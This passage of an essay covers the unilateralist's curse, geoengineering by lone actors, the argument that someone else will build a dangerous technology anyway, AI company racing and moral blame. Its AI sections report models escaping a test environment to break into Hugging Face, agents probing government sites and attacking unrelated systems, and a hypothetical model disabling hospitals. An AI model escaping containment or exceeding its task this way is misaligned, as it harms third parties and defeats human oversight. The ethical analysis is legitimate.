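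always A: 3,600 + 2,700 + 1,800 + 900 + 0 = 9,000 yen

always B: 5 × 2,700 = 13,500 yen

In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group was told to negotiate on behalf of later groups. This person's pay still depended on the present group's earnings, so they had no financial reason to do the job well. Groups with such a negotiator chose the sustainable option 60% of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28% (7 of 25) for the others.

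The negotiators seem to have changed other people's minds. By the end of the discussion, 54% of the ordinary members in their groups favoured option B, compared with 28% of people in groups without a negotiator. The effect was largest in groups where a questionnaire had identified at least one member as less concerned for others. None of the nine such groups without a negotiator chose option B, compared with 13 of the 21 that had one. When all three members were strongly concerned for others, the negotiator made little difference.

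This is encouraging, but the experiment was small, and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the 60 decisions were not independent. Kamijo and colleagues acknowledge that students may have been trying to please their professors. The students could also see members of the "future generation" sitting in the waiting room, which is much more vivid than imagining someone in 2300. One negotiator in a group of three also has far more influence than one commissioner dealing with a whole government.

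Even a persuasive representative may not speak for everyone's descendants. In two experiments with more than 3,000 people in total, *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (2025) found that participants were more willing to sacrifice for future members of their own group than for future outsiders. In one experiment, the groups were Japanese and Chinese nationals. An American commissioner for future generations might therefore do a good deal for Americans born in 2150 but very little for Malawians born that year.

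## Acting alone when others in a position to act disagree

Even a government that cared equally about everyone's descendants could misjudge a risk, and the danger grows when many governments can each act alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the Earth by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen consider it and decide against it, but the twentieth thinks it will do more good than harm and goes ahead. The temperature drops by almost a degree for everyone.

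When any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, harmful acts happen too often. This is called the unilateralist's curse. If twenty agents can each act, the most optimistic one makes the decision, and the most optimistic of twenty estimates is likely to be too high, even if all twenty agents are well-meaning and equally competent. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. If ten companies bid for an oil field, the winner is probably the one that most overestimated the amount of oil, so it pays too much.

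The introduction of wild rabbits to Australia is a real example. Many people could have done it, but in 1859 a wealthy grazier called Thomas Austin imported one or two dozen, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### How the risk grows with the number of agents

Let V be the true value of an act for everyone, where V is negative if the act is harmful. Each of N agents estimates V with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and as likely to be negative as positive.

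When V is negative, an agent acts by mistake only if their error is larger than −V. Write F(−V) for the probability that an error is no larger than that. Then:

chance that one agent holds back: F(−V)

chance that all N hold back: F(−V)ᴺ

chance that somebody acts: 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose that V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that a typical error is about as large as the harm. F(1) is then 0.841, and the chance that somebody carries out the harmful act is:

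1 agent: 1 − 0.841 = 16%

4 agents: 1 − 0.841⁴ = 50%

5 agents: 1 − 0.841⁵ = 58%

10 agents: 1 − 0.841¹⁰ = 82%

Each agent is still right 84% of the time. If the five agents voted instead, a majority would approve the act only about 3% of the time, for the same reason that large juries are reliable in Condorcet's theorem.

The curse also works in reverse when any one agent can block an act. Suppose V is +1 and five agents all have to agree. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the act harmful, so there is a 58% chance that at least one stops it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, who could return from the dead only if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have a similar power, though their vetoes often reflect national interests rather than honest mistakes. Requiring everyone's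 agreement therefore prevents many harmful acts but also many good ones, which is another reason to be wary of a universal veto.

### What a well-meaning agent should do

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone, or block something alone, should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse.

People who disagree about whether to act could start by sharing their evidence and arguments. This often helps, but they may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree after a full discussion. Sometimes the discussion itself is dangerous. For example, a group that has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV can't safely ask every virologist in the world whether to publish.

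An agent who can't consult anyone could raise their own threshold and act only if the value seems well above zero. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. These figures assume that V comes from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, that the errors are independent and equally spread out, and that every agent knows all this and uses the same threshold. With four agents, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that somebody carries out an act with a value of −1 from 50% to about 9%. It only slightly reduces the chance that somebody carries out an act with a value of +1, from near certainty to about 94%.

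Nobody can measure the value of a new technology on this scale, so the exact thresholds have little practical use. But the more people who could have acted and chose not to, the better your own reasons need to be.

The third remedy is to defer to a group. People can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if they can't communicate, act only if they think a majority would approve. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would bring the risk back down to 16%. The biologists who paused their DNA experiments before Asilomar created a procedure of this kind. Bostrom and colleagues sum up deferring as "comply in action, defy in thought," since it doesn't require anyone to change their mind.

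Somebody still has to decide whose votes count. If only those able to act can vote, the electorate will leave out the millions whom the act would affect, and may leave out people who thought the technology so dangerous that they never developed it. But a nation that intends to go ahead whatever the result arguably has no right to vote on what the others do. Bostrom and colleagues leave these questions open.

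### Would rational people fall for it?

One objection is that the curse affects only people who act on their first impression. Suppose fifteen laboratories have each discovered how to make a virus more dangerous. Publishing is equally likely to do good or harm, and the head of each laboratory independently judges which correctly 75% of the time. One of them thinks publishing would do good. Her choice matters only if the other fourteen stay silent. If they are silent because they all think publishing would do harm, the chance that she is right is less than one in a million, so she should stay silent too.

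But the others can reason in the same way. If everyone would stay silent whatever they thought, their silence tells her nothing, and she is left with her own judgement, which favours publishing. One consistent solution lies in between, with each laboratory that favours publication going ahead with a probability of about 14.5%. If publication would in fact be harmful, the chance that it happens is then:

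everyone follows their first impression: 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 99%

everyone corrects for the curse: 1 − (1 − 0.25 × 0.145)¹⁵ = 43%

a majority vote: 2%

So rational agents can avoid much of the unilateralist's curse without talking to each other, but they still do far worse than if they voted. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that ideally rational agents would correct for the curse, but doubt that real people can usually do the reasoning this requires.

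### How often it matters

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that existing institutions already deal with many cases. Suppose a chemist finds a promising malaria drug, and a computer model predicts possible side effects. The chemist should almost certainly pass the drug on anyway, because several later stages of testing are meant to catch dangerous drugs. A market economy also depends on inventors who pursue ideas that most people think are worthless.

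Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such protection exists, which he considers likely with small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated industries and new technologies. His example is leaded petrol in the 1920s, when governments had no effective way to catch a pollutant that turned out to be disastrous. This is a sensible limit on the theory, which still applies to most of the decisions that could endanger everyone.

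A more hostile essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, cites heroes from history, including Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who told his colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that a principle of conformity would add to it. An early draft by Bostrom and colleagues mentioned that their principle could be taken to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

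Bostrom and colleagues partly concede the point, accepting that the world might not be better off if everyone had always followed the principle. They suggest that people may remember lone successes more easily than lone failures, but that past scholars may also have been so deferential that the curse did some good by offsetting their deference. They think such a benefit is less likely in science today, where researchers win prizes for being original.

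Several of the heroes are poor tests of the theory. It concerns well-meaning people who disagree about the common good, which does not describe the slaveholders who opposed Tubman. Petrov's lone decision was to hold back. Semmelweis fits better, because the other doctors presumably wanted their patients to live. But if he had been wrong, they could have stopped washing their hands. The release of a self-spreading organism can't be undone in that way, and someone who wants to release one can usually argue for the idea without carrying it out.

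Whistleblowers are a harder case because the act they take alone is speaking out. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most others with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the relevant voters might include the public, who might well have approved. That seems right, but it lets a lone actor escape the principle by choosing voters who are more likely to approve.

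### Shared mistakes and selfish motives

The model assumes that the agents make independent mistakes. But if ten governments all rely on the same climate model, their errors will be similar. If the errors are identical, ten governments are no more likely to act than one, so the risk is 16% instead of 82%. However, a vote no longer helps either, because everyone makes the same mistake. If a shared mistake makes an act with a value of −1 look on average like one with a value of 0, a majority of five will approve it half the time.

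The agents also have to care about the common good. Suppose instead that each expects a private gain from acting, in money or fame, and gives it a weight of 1. With V at −1, each now has a 50% chance of acting, and the chance that at least one of four does so is:

1 − 0.5⁴ = 94%

Better information won't stop an agent who knows that an act is harmful but still wants the gain. Racing against a rival adds another motive and requires different remedies.

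### The first edited babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited the embryos that became the three children. In November 2018, he announced the birth of the first two, twin girls. He was trying to protect them from HIV by disabling a gene for a protein that the virus commonly uses to enter cells.

In 2015 the organisers of an international summit had already called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. A 2017 report by the American National Academies was more permissive, but only for serious diseases and where parents had no reasonable alternative. The twins' father had HIV, but doctors can already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm.

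The case shows why near-unanimity in a field gives little protection. Suppose that an act is so clearly bad that V is −3. A single scientist will then misjudge it only about once in 740 times. But if 1,000 scientists have the skills and equipment, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

1 − 0.99865¹⁰⁰⁰ = 74%

Bostrom's remedies would have been easy to apply to He Jiankui's plan, because nobody had to guess what the others thought. Some foreign scientists knew about the plan, and a few privately advised against it, but none stopped it. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, finding that he and two colleagues had forged ethical review papers and acted for fame and profit. If the court was right, an honest mistake explains at most part of what happened, and a principle for well-meaning people would not have been enough without someone to enforce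 it.

The summit's standard has the opposite weakness. If "broad societal consensus" means hardly anyone objects, a small group could block even a safe treatment for a fatal disease. Even the British citizens' jury was divided over whether to consider changing the law.

### Cooling the planet alone

For the twenty nations in the opening example, the formula gives a 97% chance that someone sprays if V is −1. Armstrong thinks most cities could afford to spray, but that one is very unlikely to try against the wishes of the rest of the world.

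More recent work suggests that far fewer could succeed. Salata Institute's *New paper* summarises a 2025 study by Joshua Horton, Wake Smith and David Keith of what it would take to cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century. According to the study, this would need at least a hundred specialised aircraft, which only ten states could manage, and only the United States and China could do it against strong opposition. With two agents instead of twenty, the formula gives 29%. In November 2026, Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* likewise described rogue players as unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature.

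*The Geoengineering Put* (2026) argues instead that spraying is cheap and easy enough for one country suffering badly from heat to do it alone. A credible threat to do so might also push other countries to organise a joint programme first. The two views are closer than they look, because a country too weak to defy determined opposition might still go ahead if the opposition were half-hearted, or if the country wanted less than a degree of cooling.

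Stopping such a programme once it was large would be dangerous. The particles mask the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases, so if spraying stopped suddenly, the masking would disappear within one to three years. A nation that started alone could therefore leave the others to choose between continuing a programme they had opposed and suffering a rapid rise in temperature.

Private companies have already begun geoengineering on a tiny scale. Make Sunsets, an American start-up founded in 2022, releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. It had released 213 by its own count, according to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*, and Mexico responded to its early launches by banning the practice. The company could still launch in the United States, which illustrates Bostrom and colleagues' point that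 the country with the most favourable view of an idea is the most likely to allow it under its national laws. Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) reports that the company was still selling credits in December 2026 and had $527,318 in cash, enough for about 13 months.

These releases are too small to cool the planet measurably. NDTV Profit's *Hacking the Planet Needs Guardrails And Guidelines* quotes Luke Iseman, who runs the company, as calling it "part entrepreneurial and part provocation". The main harm so far may be to other researchers, many of whom complain that the company has made it harder to get approval for scientific studies.

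Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, is a more serious prospect. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that the company has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles and a way to spread them from aircraft, and that it hopes to sell the system to governments. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported in March that the company planned to begin outdoor experiments as early as April 2026. The UN's biodiversity treaty contains a de facto moratorium on large-scale climate interventions but does not explicitly forbid small-scale commercial research.

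Yanai Yedvab, one of Stardust's founders, told the Independent that "it would be irresponsible not to do the work now", because governments may one day need the technology urgently. Marcus, in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*, also describes two experiments that opponents stopped: a 2021 plan to release chalk-like dust over Sweden, which the Indigenous Saami people opposed, and a 2024 test in Alameda, California, that sprayed sea salt from an old aircraft carrier. If every community can stop every experiment, useful research may never happen, just as a single refusal kept Baldr from returning from the dead. But Alameda residents complained that nobody had consulted them, which the organisers could have done before they started spraying.

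Stardust's staff called deployment premature in *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, May 2026). They proposed four phases, starting with trials using minuscule amounts of material and moving on to small groups of states. They said governments or international bodies should lead any test large enough to affect the climate, with rules already in place. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir and three of the same colleagues, 3 December 2026) again presented the particles as a way to build the measuring tools that any decision would need.

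This plan is much closer to the principle of conformity than Make Sunsets' balloons are. Stardust's investors, however, will probably make money only if governments eventually buy the system. Selling it could increase the number of states able to act (the N in the formula), even if Stardust never released a large quantity itself.

More discussion among the people who could act would help. In October 2026, more than 250 researchers, advocates and funders met in Reykjavik for three days to discuss deliberate interventions in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) found the field still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. People can compare estimates at a closed meeting like this, though any agreement they reach wouldn't bind governments that didn't attend.

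Yahav and colleagues suggest marking the particles with trace elements, so that anyone with the right equipment could sample the air and work out who had released them. That would make it harder to cheat on an agreement between countries. Without an agreement, the markers would only show which country had gone ahead alone.

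## Answering the argument that someone else will do it anyway

A government that expected a rival to start spraying particles to cool the planet might decide to go first because its own particles were safer. It could wish that nobody had ever thought of spraying and still argue that, if somebody is going to do it anyway, a careful country should. The same argument applies to any dangerous technology. If people will build it regardless, a careful builder does good by building it first.

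Amodei gives a version of this argument to explain why he helped found Anthropic, an AI company, despite fearing AI. He thought a careful company could make the overall risk lower than it would be without that company, because other companies would copy its safety methods and compete with it for staff. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, even people who wish nobody would build powerful AI are better off with Anthropic than without it.

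### Making no difference

A weaker version of the argument claims only that taking part does no harm. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but correctly points out that someone else would otherwise take the job. Glover replies that this reasoning would excuse almost anything, even working as a hired killer, since someone else will always be willing to do it. Yet anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find the excuse hard to answer.

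Sometimes the excuse rests on counting tiny harms as zero. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's bowl of 100 beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice one missing bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers have again lost their whole lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each of the 100 villagers, which adds up to one lunch.

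The argument is harder to answer when one person's act really does change nothing. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and that either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), however, Jackson thinks that people who judge acts by their consequences have no reason to accept this answer, and Eggleston thinks it conflicts with other things Parfit says.

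In another of Parfit's cases, X has poisoned a man, who will soon die in agony. Y can save someone else's life, but only by also killing the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it, and that X is the real murderer. A careful builder would claim to be like this Y, making the best of a danger that someone else created. The comparison works only if the rival would have gone ahead whatever the careful builder did. If each is building because it fears the other, they are more like the two gunmen.

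Glover himself replies to the chemical weapons scientist by looking for side effects. The scientist could do more useful research elsewhere, which the next candidate might not have done. A refusal on principle might also influence colleagues, and each refusal could make the next one easier, in what he calls a spiral. But he admits that these effects will not always be large enough to justify refusing. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have good reason to take the job.

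### George the chemist

Bernard Williams had described a very similar person in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George is a chemist in poor health who can't find work, and his young children are suffering because of it. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

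So George would slow the research down by joining. Utilitarians must say that he should obviously accept, but Williams doubts that it is obvious. He thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If a person has to drop their deepest commitments whenever somebody else's plans make that the best option, they lose their integrity.

Glover replies that someone who refuses may be putting their own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. We can admire a person who cannot bring themselves to do something terrible and still think they made the wrong decision. That seems right when the stakes are high enough. If joining a project really would cut the risk of human extinction by four percentage points, joining would mean 320 million fewer expected deaths, and preferring not to be involved would be a poor reason to refuse.

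But George's case differs from an AI company's in two ways. There is only one job, so by taking it he keeps the other man out. And he can do good by working slowly, whereas a company that wants to build a technology first has to work fast.

### When building it first lowers the risk

Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if I build the technology, *s* the risk if my rival builds it, and *q* the chance that the rival succeeds if I stay out. Assume for now that if I build it, the rival gives up. Taking part then lowers the risk only if:

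r < q × s

Suppose that my version carries a 5% risk, my rival's carries 10%, and the rival has a 90% chance of succeeding without me:

if I stay out: 0.9 × 10% = 9%

if I build it: 5%

So if avoiding catastrophe is all that matters, I should build it. But this depends heavily on *q*. If the rival has less than a 50% chance of succeeding, I should stay out, even though my version is twice as safe.

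When the rival would succeed also matters. Suppose the rival would need five more years, and safety research in that time would reduce its risk from 10% to 4%. If I stay out, the risk is then 0.9 × 4% = 3.6%, which is lower than my 5%. The argument that someone else will do it anyway is therefore much weaker if the rival is years from succeeding than if it would succeed next year.

The assumption that the rival gives up is true of George's job but seldom of a race. Suppose instead that each of us has an even chance of finishing first, and that only the first version matters:

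0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 10% = 7.5%

Taking part still helps a little. But my entry may frighten the rival into skipping safety tests. If that raises the rival's risk to 15%, the result reverses:

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10%

This is worse than the 9% if I had stayed out. In fact, the benefit disappears once my entry pushes the rival's risk above 13%. And if we both release our versions, which is what AI companies normally do, the risk is 14.5% even if the rival does not hurry at all, assuming the two dangers are independent:

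1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 14.5%

A builder can still reply, as Amodei does, that setting a good example makes rivals safer. In the last calculation, the builder's example would have to cut the rival's risk from 10% to about 4% to bring the total below 9%. That is possible, but the builder has to show that the effect is that large.

### Several companies can't all be the safest

Everyone who uses this argument has to believe that they are safer than whoever would otherwise win. Suppose three companies each put their own risk at 5% and the others' at 10%. At most one of them can be right. If all three are wrong and each release really carries an independent 10% risk, the total is:

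1 − 0.9³ = 27%

Each company joined the race in order to lower the risk from 9% to 5%. People who underestimate the risk they pose are also the most likely to join. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic agent decides for everyone.

The companies' estimates of *q* have a similar problem. Each may be right that the others will go ahead, but only because the others are saying the same about it. In another of Williams's examples, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, and offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one himself. Williams remarks that if Jim refused and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, "like most who use that phrase". A company that says its competitors leave it no choice is presumably sincere, but it does have a choice, and the company is part of the reason its competitors say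 the same.

### The race with Germany

Scientists on the Manhattan Project had a much better claim that somebody worse would build the technology first. Ord (2022) describes how the race began in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret because of its military uses. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium atoms can split. Early in 1939 Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to keep their work secret too, but a French team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie published its results in March and April. On 29 April German officials met secretly to discuss nuclear fission, and a project in the war office followed immediately.

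"Someone else will do it" was plainly true of the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, which Joliot-Curie, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of within about a week of each other after the news of fission. It was much less true of the bomb. All five major powers that Ord considers tried to build one during the war, but only the American project, which had British help, succeeded. The Germans apparently never considered the fast-neutron design that a uranium bomb needs. Even the American project was poorly run and short of money for three years, then spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

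Nobody in Britain or America could have known this in 1939. Germany had excellent physicists and a head start, and a bomb in Hitler's hands would have been a disaster. With *q* apparently high and *s* enormous, joining the project was reasonable. But German officials decided against an all-out effort in 1942, so for more than two years the Americans had almost no competition. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. *q* was now close to zero, so the argument no longer supported building any bomb.

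Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944, after he heard that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. He later wrote that some colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, some because the bomb might save American lives in the war against Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. Glover wrote that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less", but Rotblat's act could do little of that at the time because, at his superiors' request, he told colleagues he was leaving out of worry for his wife in Poland.

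Germany surrendered in May 1945. In June, a committee of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on a city, and warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race. A few days later, a panel that included Oppenheimer and Compton advised that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. In July, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition to President Truman. *Principles for the AGI Race* recounts that the petition asked Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender and let it accept or refuse them before he used the bomb. The petition never reached him, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, responded by looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the law.

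So the project continued after its original reason was gone. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the scientists had never tried harder to speed up the work than after Germany surrendered. The new reason, ending the war with Japan sooner, may have been a good one, but it was a reason to use a bomb rather than to get one first. The Soviet Union later became the "someone else." It tested a bomb in 1949, after its spies had learned a great deal from the American project, so the Americans had raised *q* for their next rival. Einstein, who in 1939 had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, later said that he "would have done nothing" if he had known the Germans would fail.

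### How AI companies use the argument

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with others that December. Amodei and several colleagues later left to start Anthropic, and Musk, who had fallen out with Altman, started xAI. The founders of these companies had other motives too, but distrust of whoever was ahead helped turn one feared leader into four competitors. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" and hurried to catch up, the kind of reaction that reversed the calculation above.

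Amodei acknowledges part of this problem. He writes that a leading company can pull others towards safety more strongly, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead, and he thinks its record validates its strategy on balance. That judgment is hard to check, because nobody can observe how fast competitors would have moved without Anthropic.

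Events in 2026 partly tested whether a company can slow down while others race. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, after one of its unreleased models escaped its test environment. It used the time to tighten security and expand monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Not all of its competitors followed, as the title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests. In September, OpenAI paused again, this time because its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways (KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*).

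OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing the first pause. A company with a three-month lead can stop for two weeks without being overtaken, so the argument that someone else will do it anyway is no reason to refuse a pause shorter than its lead. But both of OpenAI's pauses were short and followed trouble with its own models, so they are poor evidence that any company would stop for a year while its competitors continued.

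Amodei's plan of 12 September relies mostly on companies slowing down together. His stated reasons are that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task. The only step Anthropic took alone was to let in outside evaluators, which makes it easier to check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down but doesn't slow any company down. Amodei wrote, "We owe it to humanity to try" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*).

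The other leaders' replies weaken the argument that each company must race because the rest will. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, that Musk backed the call, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. In Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, however, Musk says research is unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from release. If all four meant what they said, the main American rivals each preferred a slower race but lacked an agreement to slow down.

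Their companies had a chance to make one when they signed the White House accord on 29 September. None of the four layers of oversight described in Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* limits how fast a company may go, although the companies promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports limits on China's access to advanced chips. This is a serious concern, since American companies can't bind Chinese ones. But it justifies American companies moving only as fast as they must to stay ahead of China, which may be much slower than they must move to stay ahead of each other.

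### What someone who relies on the argument owes

William Saunders worked on AI safety at OpenAI for three years and resigned after losing trust in its leadership. His essay proposes principles for people who think they have to race. He defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad because you think it is better for the world that you win.

A racer should write down beforehand what would make them stop, and have a realistic plan for stopping. Saunders names two conditions: a lead large enough that speed is no longer necessary, and a change in either side that makes your own victory less valuable. If the Manhattan Project's leaders had set such a condition in 1942, the papers from Strasbourg would have shown that it was met. For an AI company, stopping could mean making existing models more reliable instead of building more capable ones. Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic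 came to think safe AI impossible is a condition about *r*. A company that also cites China needs a condition about *q*, such as what evidence of a Chinese slowdown would be enough for it to stop.

The racer also has to find out whether the race is close. Saunders describes a racer who fails to check as racing their own shadow. He wants people to track which data centres China is actually building, rather than rely on rough guesses about how fast it could build them. He adds that a competitor close behind may be keeping up only by copying the leader, and may be unable to go any faster alone. If so, *q* is lower than it looks, and the leader could slow the whole race by slowing down.

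Because these estimates are so uncertain, the expected benefits should exceed the expected harms by some margin. Saunders thinks that when a decision puts others at significant risk, benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms are not enough, but ten times might be. In the first example, building the technology removed a 9% risk and created a 5% one, a ratio of 1.8. To reach ten, my version's risk would have to be 0.9% or lower. Few people who put the risk from AI at 10% or more could claim a risk that low for their own company. A margin that strict would sometimes let a worse rival win, but it would also stop most of the companies that wrongly think they are the safest.

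Most importantly, someone who says they would rather nobody raced should try to end the race. Parfit's general reason is that even if your act was the best available to you alone, you may not have done what you ought to, because you should also have asked whether you belong to a group that could do better together. If you could have persuaded the group to do better, you should have.

Suppose an agreement among the leading companies would cut the chance that anyone builds the technology in the next few years from 90% to 30%. With a 10% risk from whoever breaks it, the total is:

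0.3 × 10% = 3%

This leaky agreement carries less risk than the 5% that the careful builder offered. Even if an attempt to reach it had only a one-in-ten chance of success, trying would reduce the expected risk by 0.2 percentage points, or 16 million expected deaths among eight billion people. Parfit warns against ignoring small chances when so many people are affected. Trying also requires few resources compared with racing, as Saunders says of diplomacy, and people who never try can't claim to know that it would fail.

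By this standard, Amodei's and Altman's calls for common standards count in their favour, and Amodei has gone further by asking for legislation that would bind his own company. Saunders saw little of this in his time at OpenAI. He gives the company partial credit for one failed attempt at an alternative to racing and for its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, though he thought the promise mostly unrealistic. Such a promise requires nothing of the company until a competitor is close to AGI, and the company itself would judge whether that competitor was careful enough.

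## Assigning blame and making amends

A company would be easy to blame if it wrote down what would make it stop and then carried on when that happened, but most cases are harder. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) explains that philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone. The person must have had enough control over what they did and known enough about what they were doing. In an example from Alvarez and Littlejohn's *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, you poison someone by putting sugar in the tea, but you have a perfectly good excuse because you didn't know that the sugar contained arsenic.

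Suppose an AI company releases a model that is very good at breaking into computers. The company's safety team had objected in writing, estimating a 1% chance of disaster, and the chief executive read the memo and went ahead. An engineer built the software that lets the model work for days without supervision. An investor threatened to withhold money if the release was late. The national legislature left a safety bill in committee for two years. A month after the release, the model shuts down several hospitals' computers, and 300 people die.

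### Control and knowledge

Pressure from competitors is a weak excuse for the chief executive, because losing customers is not comparable to being threatened with death. A better excuse is that nobody told the model to attack a hospital. In a real case in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the models seemingly did this without express instruction from a human. But even if a model chooses its own target, the company decides whether to run it, what it can reach and who is watching, just as someone who keeps a tiger controls the fence.

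Philosophers disagree more about knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes two main disputes, over whether people must realise that they are doing wrong and whether they must foresee the consequences. The chief executive knew about the 1% risk but may have sincerely thought that progress justified it. That seems a much worse excuse than not knowing about the arsenic, and many people would think less of someone who saw nothing wrong with the gamble. Sincere belief is a somewhat better excuse where thoughtful people disagree, for instance about how much future generations count.

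The safety team had warned of a disaster, so it is no excuse that nobody predicted the model would attack those hospitals. Similarly, a driver who hits a child while speeding past a school is still to blame, even though he couldn't have known which child would step into the road.

### When not knowing is a fault

Now suppose the chief executive never opened the memo. In 1877 the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants across the ocean. The shipowner doubts it is seaworthy, but he talks himself out of his doubts and skips an expensive inspection. The ship sinks and he collects the insurance. He sincerely believes the ship is safe when it sails, but Clifford thinks he is guilty of the deaths because he has no right to believe it on the evidence he has.

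Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two views about when such ignorance is culpable. Volitionists blame people for it only if they were aware that they should have found out more, while attributionists blame them whenever it comes from a lack of moral concern. The shipowner is guilty on both views. But if an owner is so careless that he never thinks to inspect the ship, volitionists have to excuse him, which rewards him for caring so little. Attributionists can blame him, but they have to work out whether he was callous or only exhausted.

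This dispute matters less for people in charge of dangerous technology, because they almost certainly know they ought to check for risks. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A chief executive who has said this can't plausibly claim that they never thought to read a safety memo.

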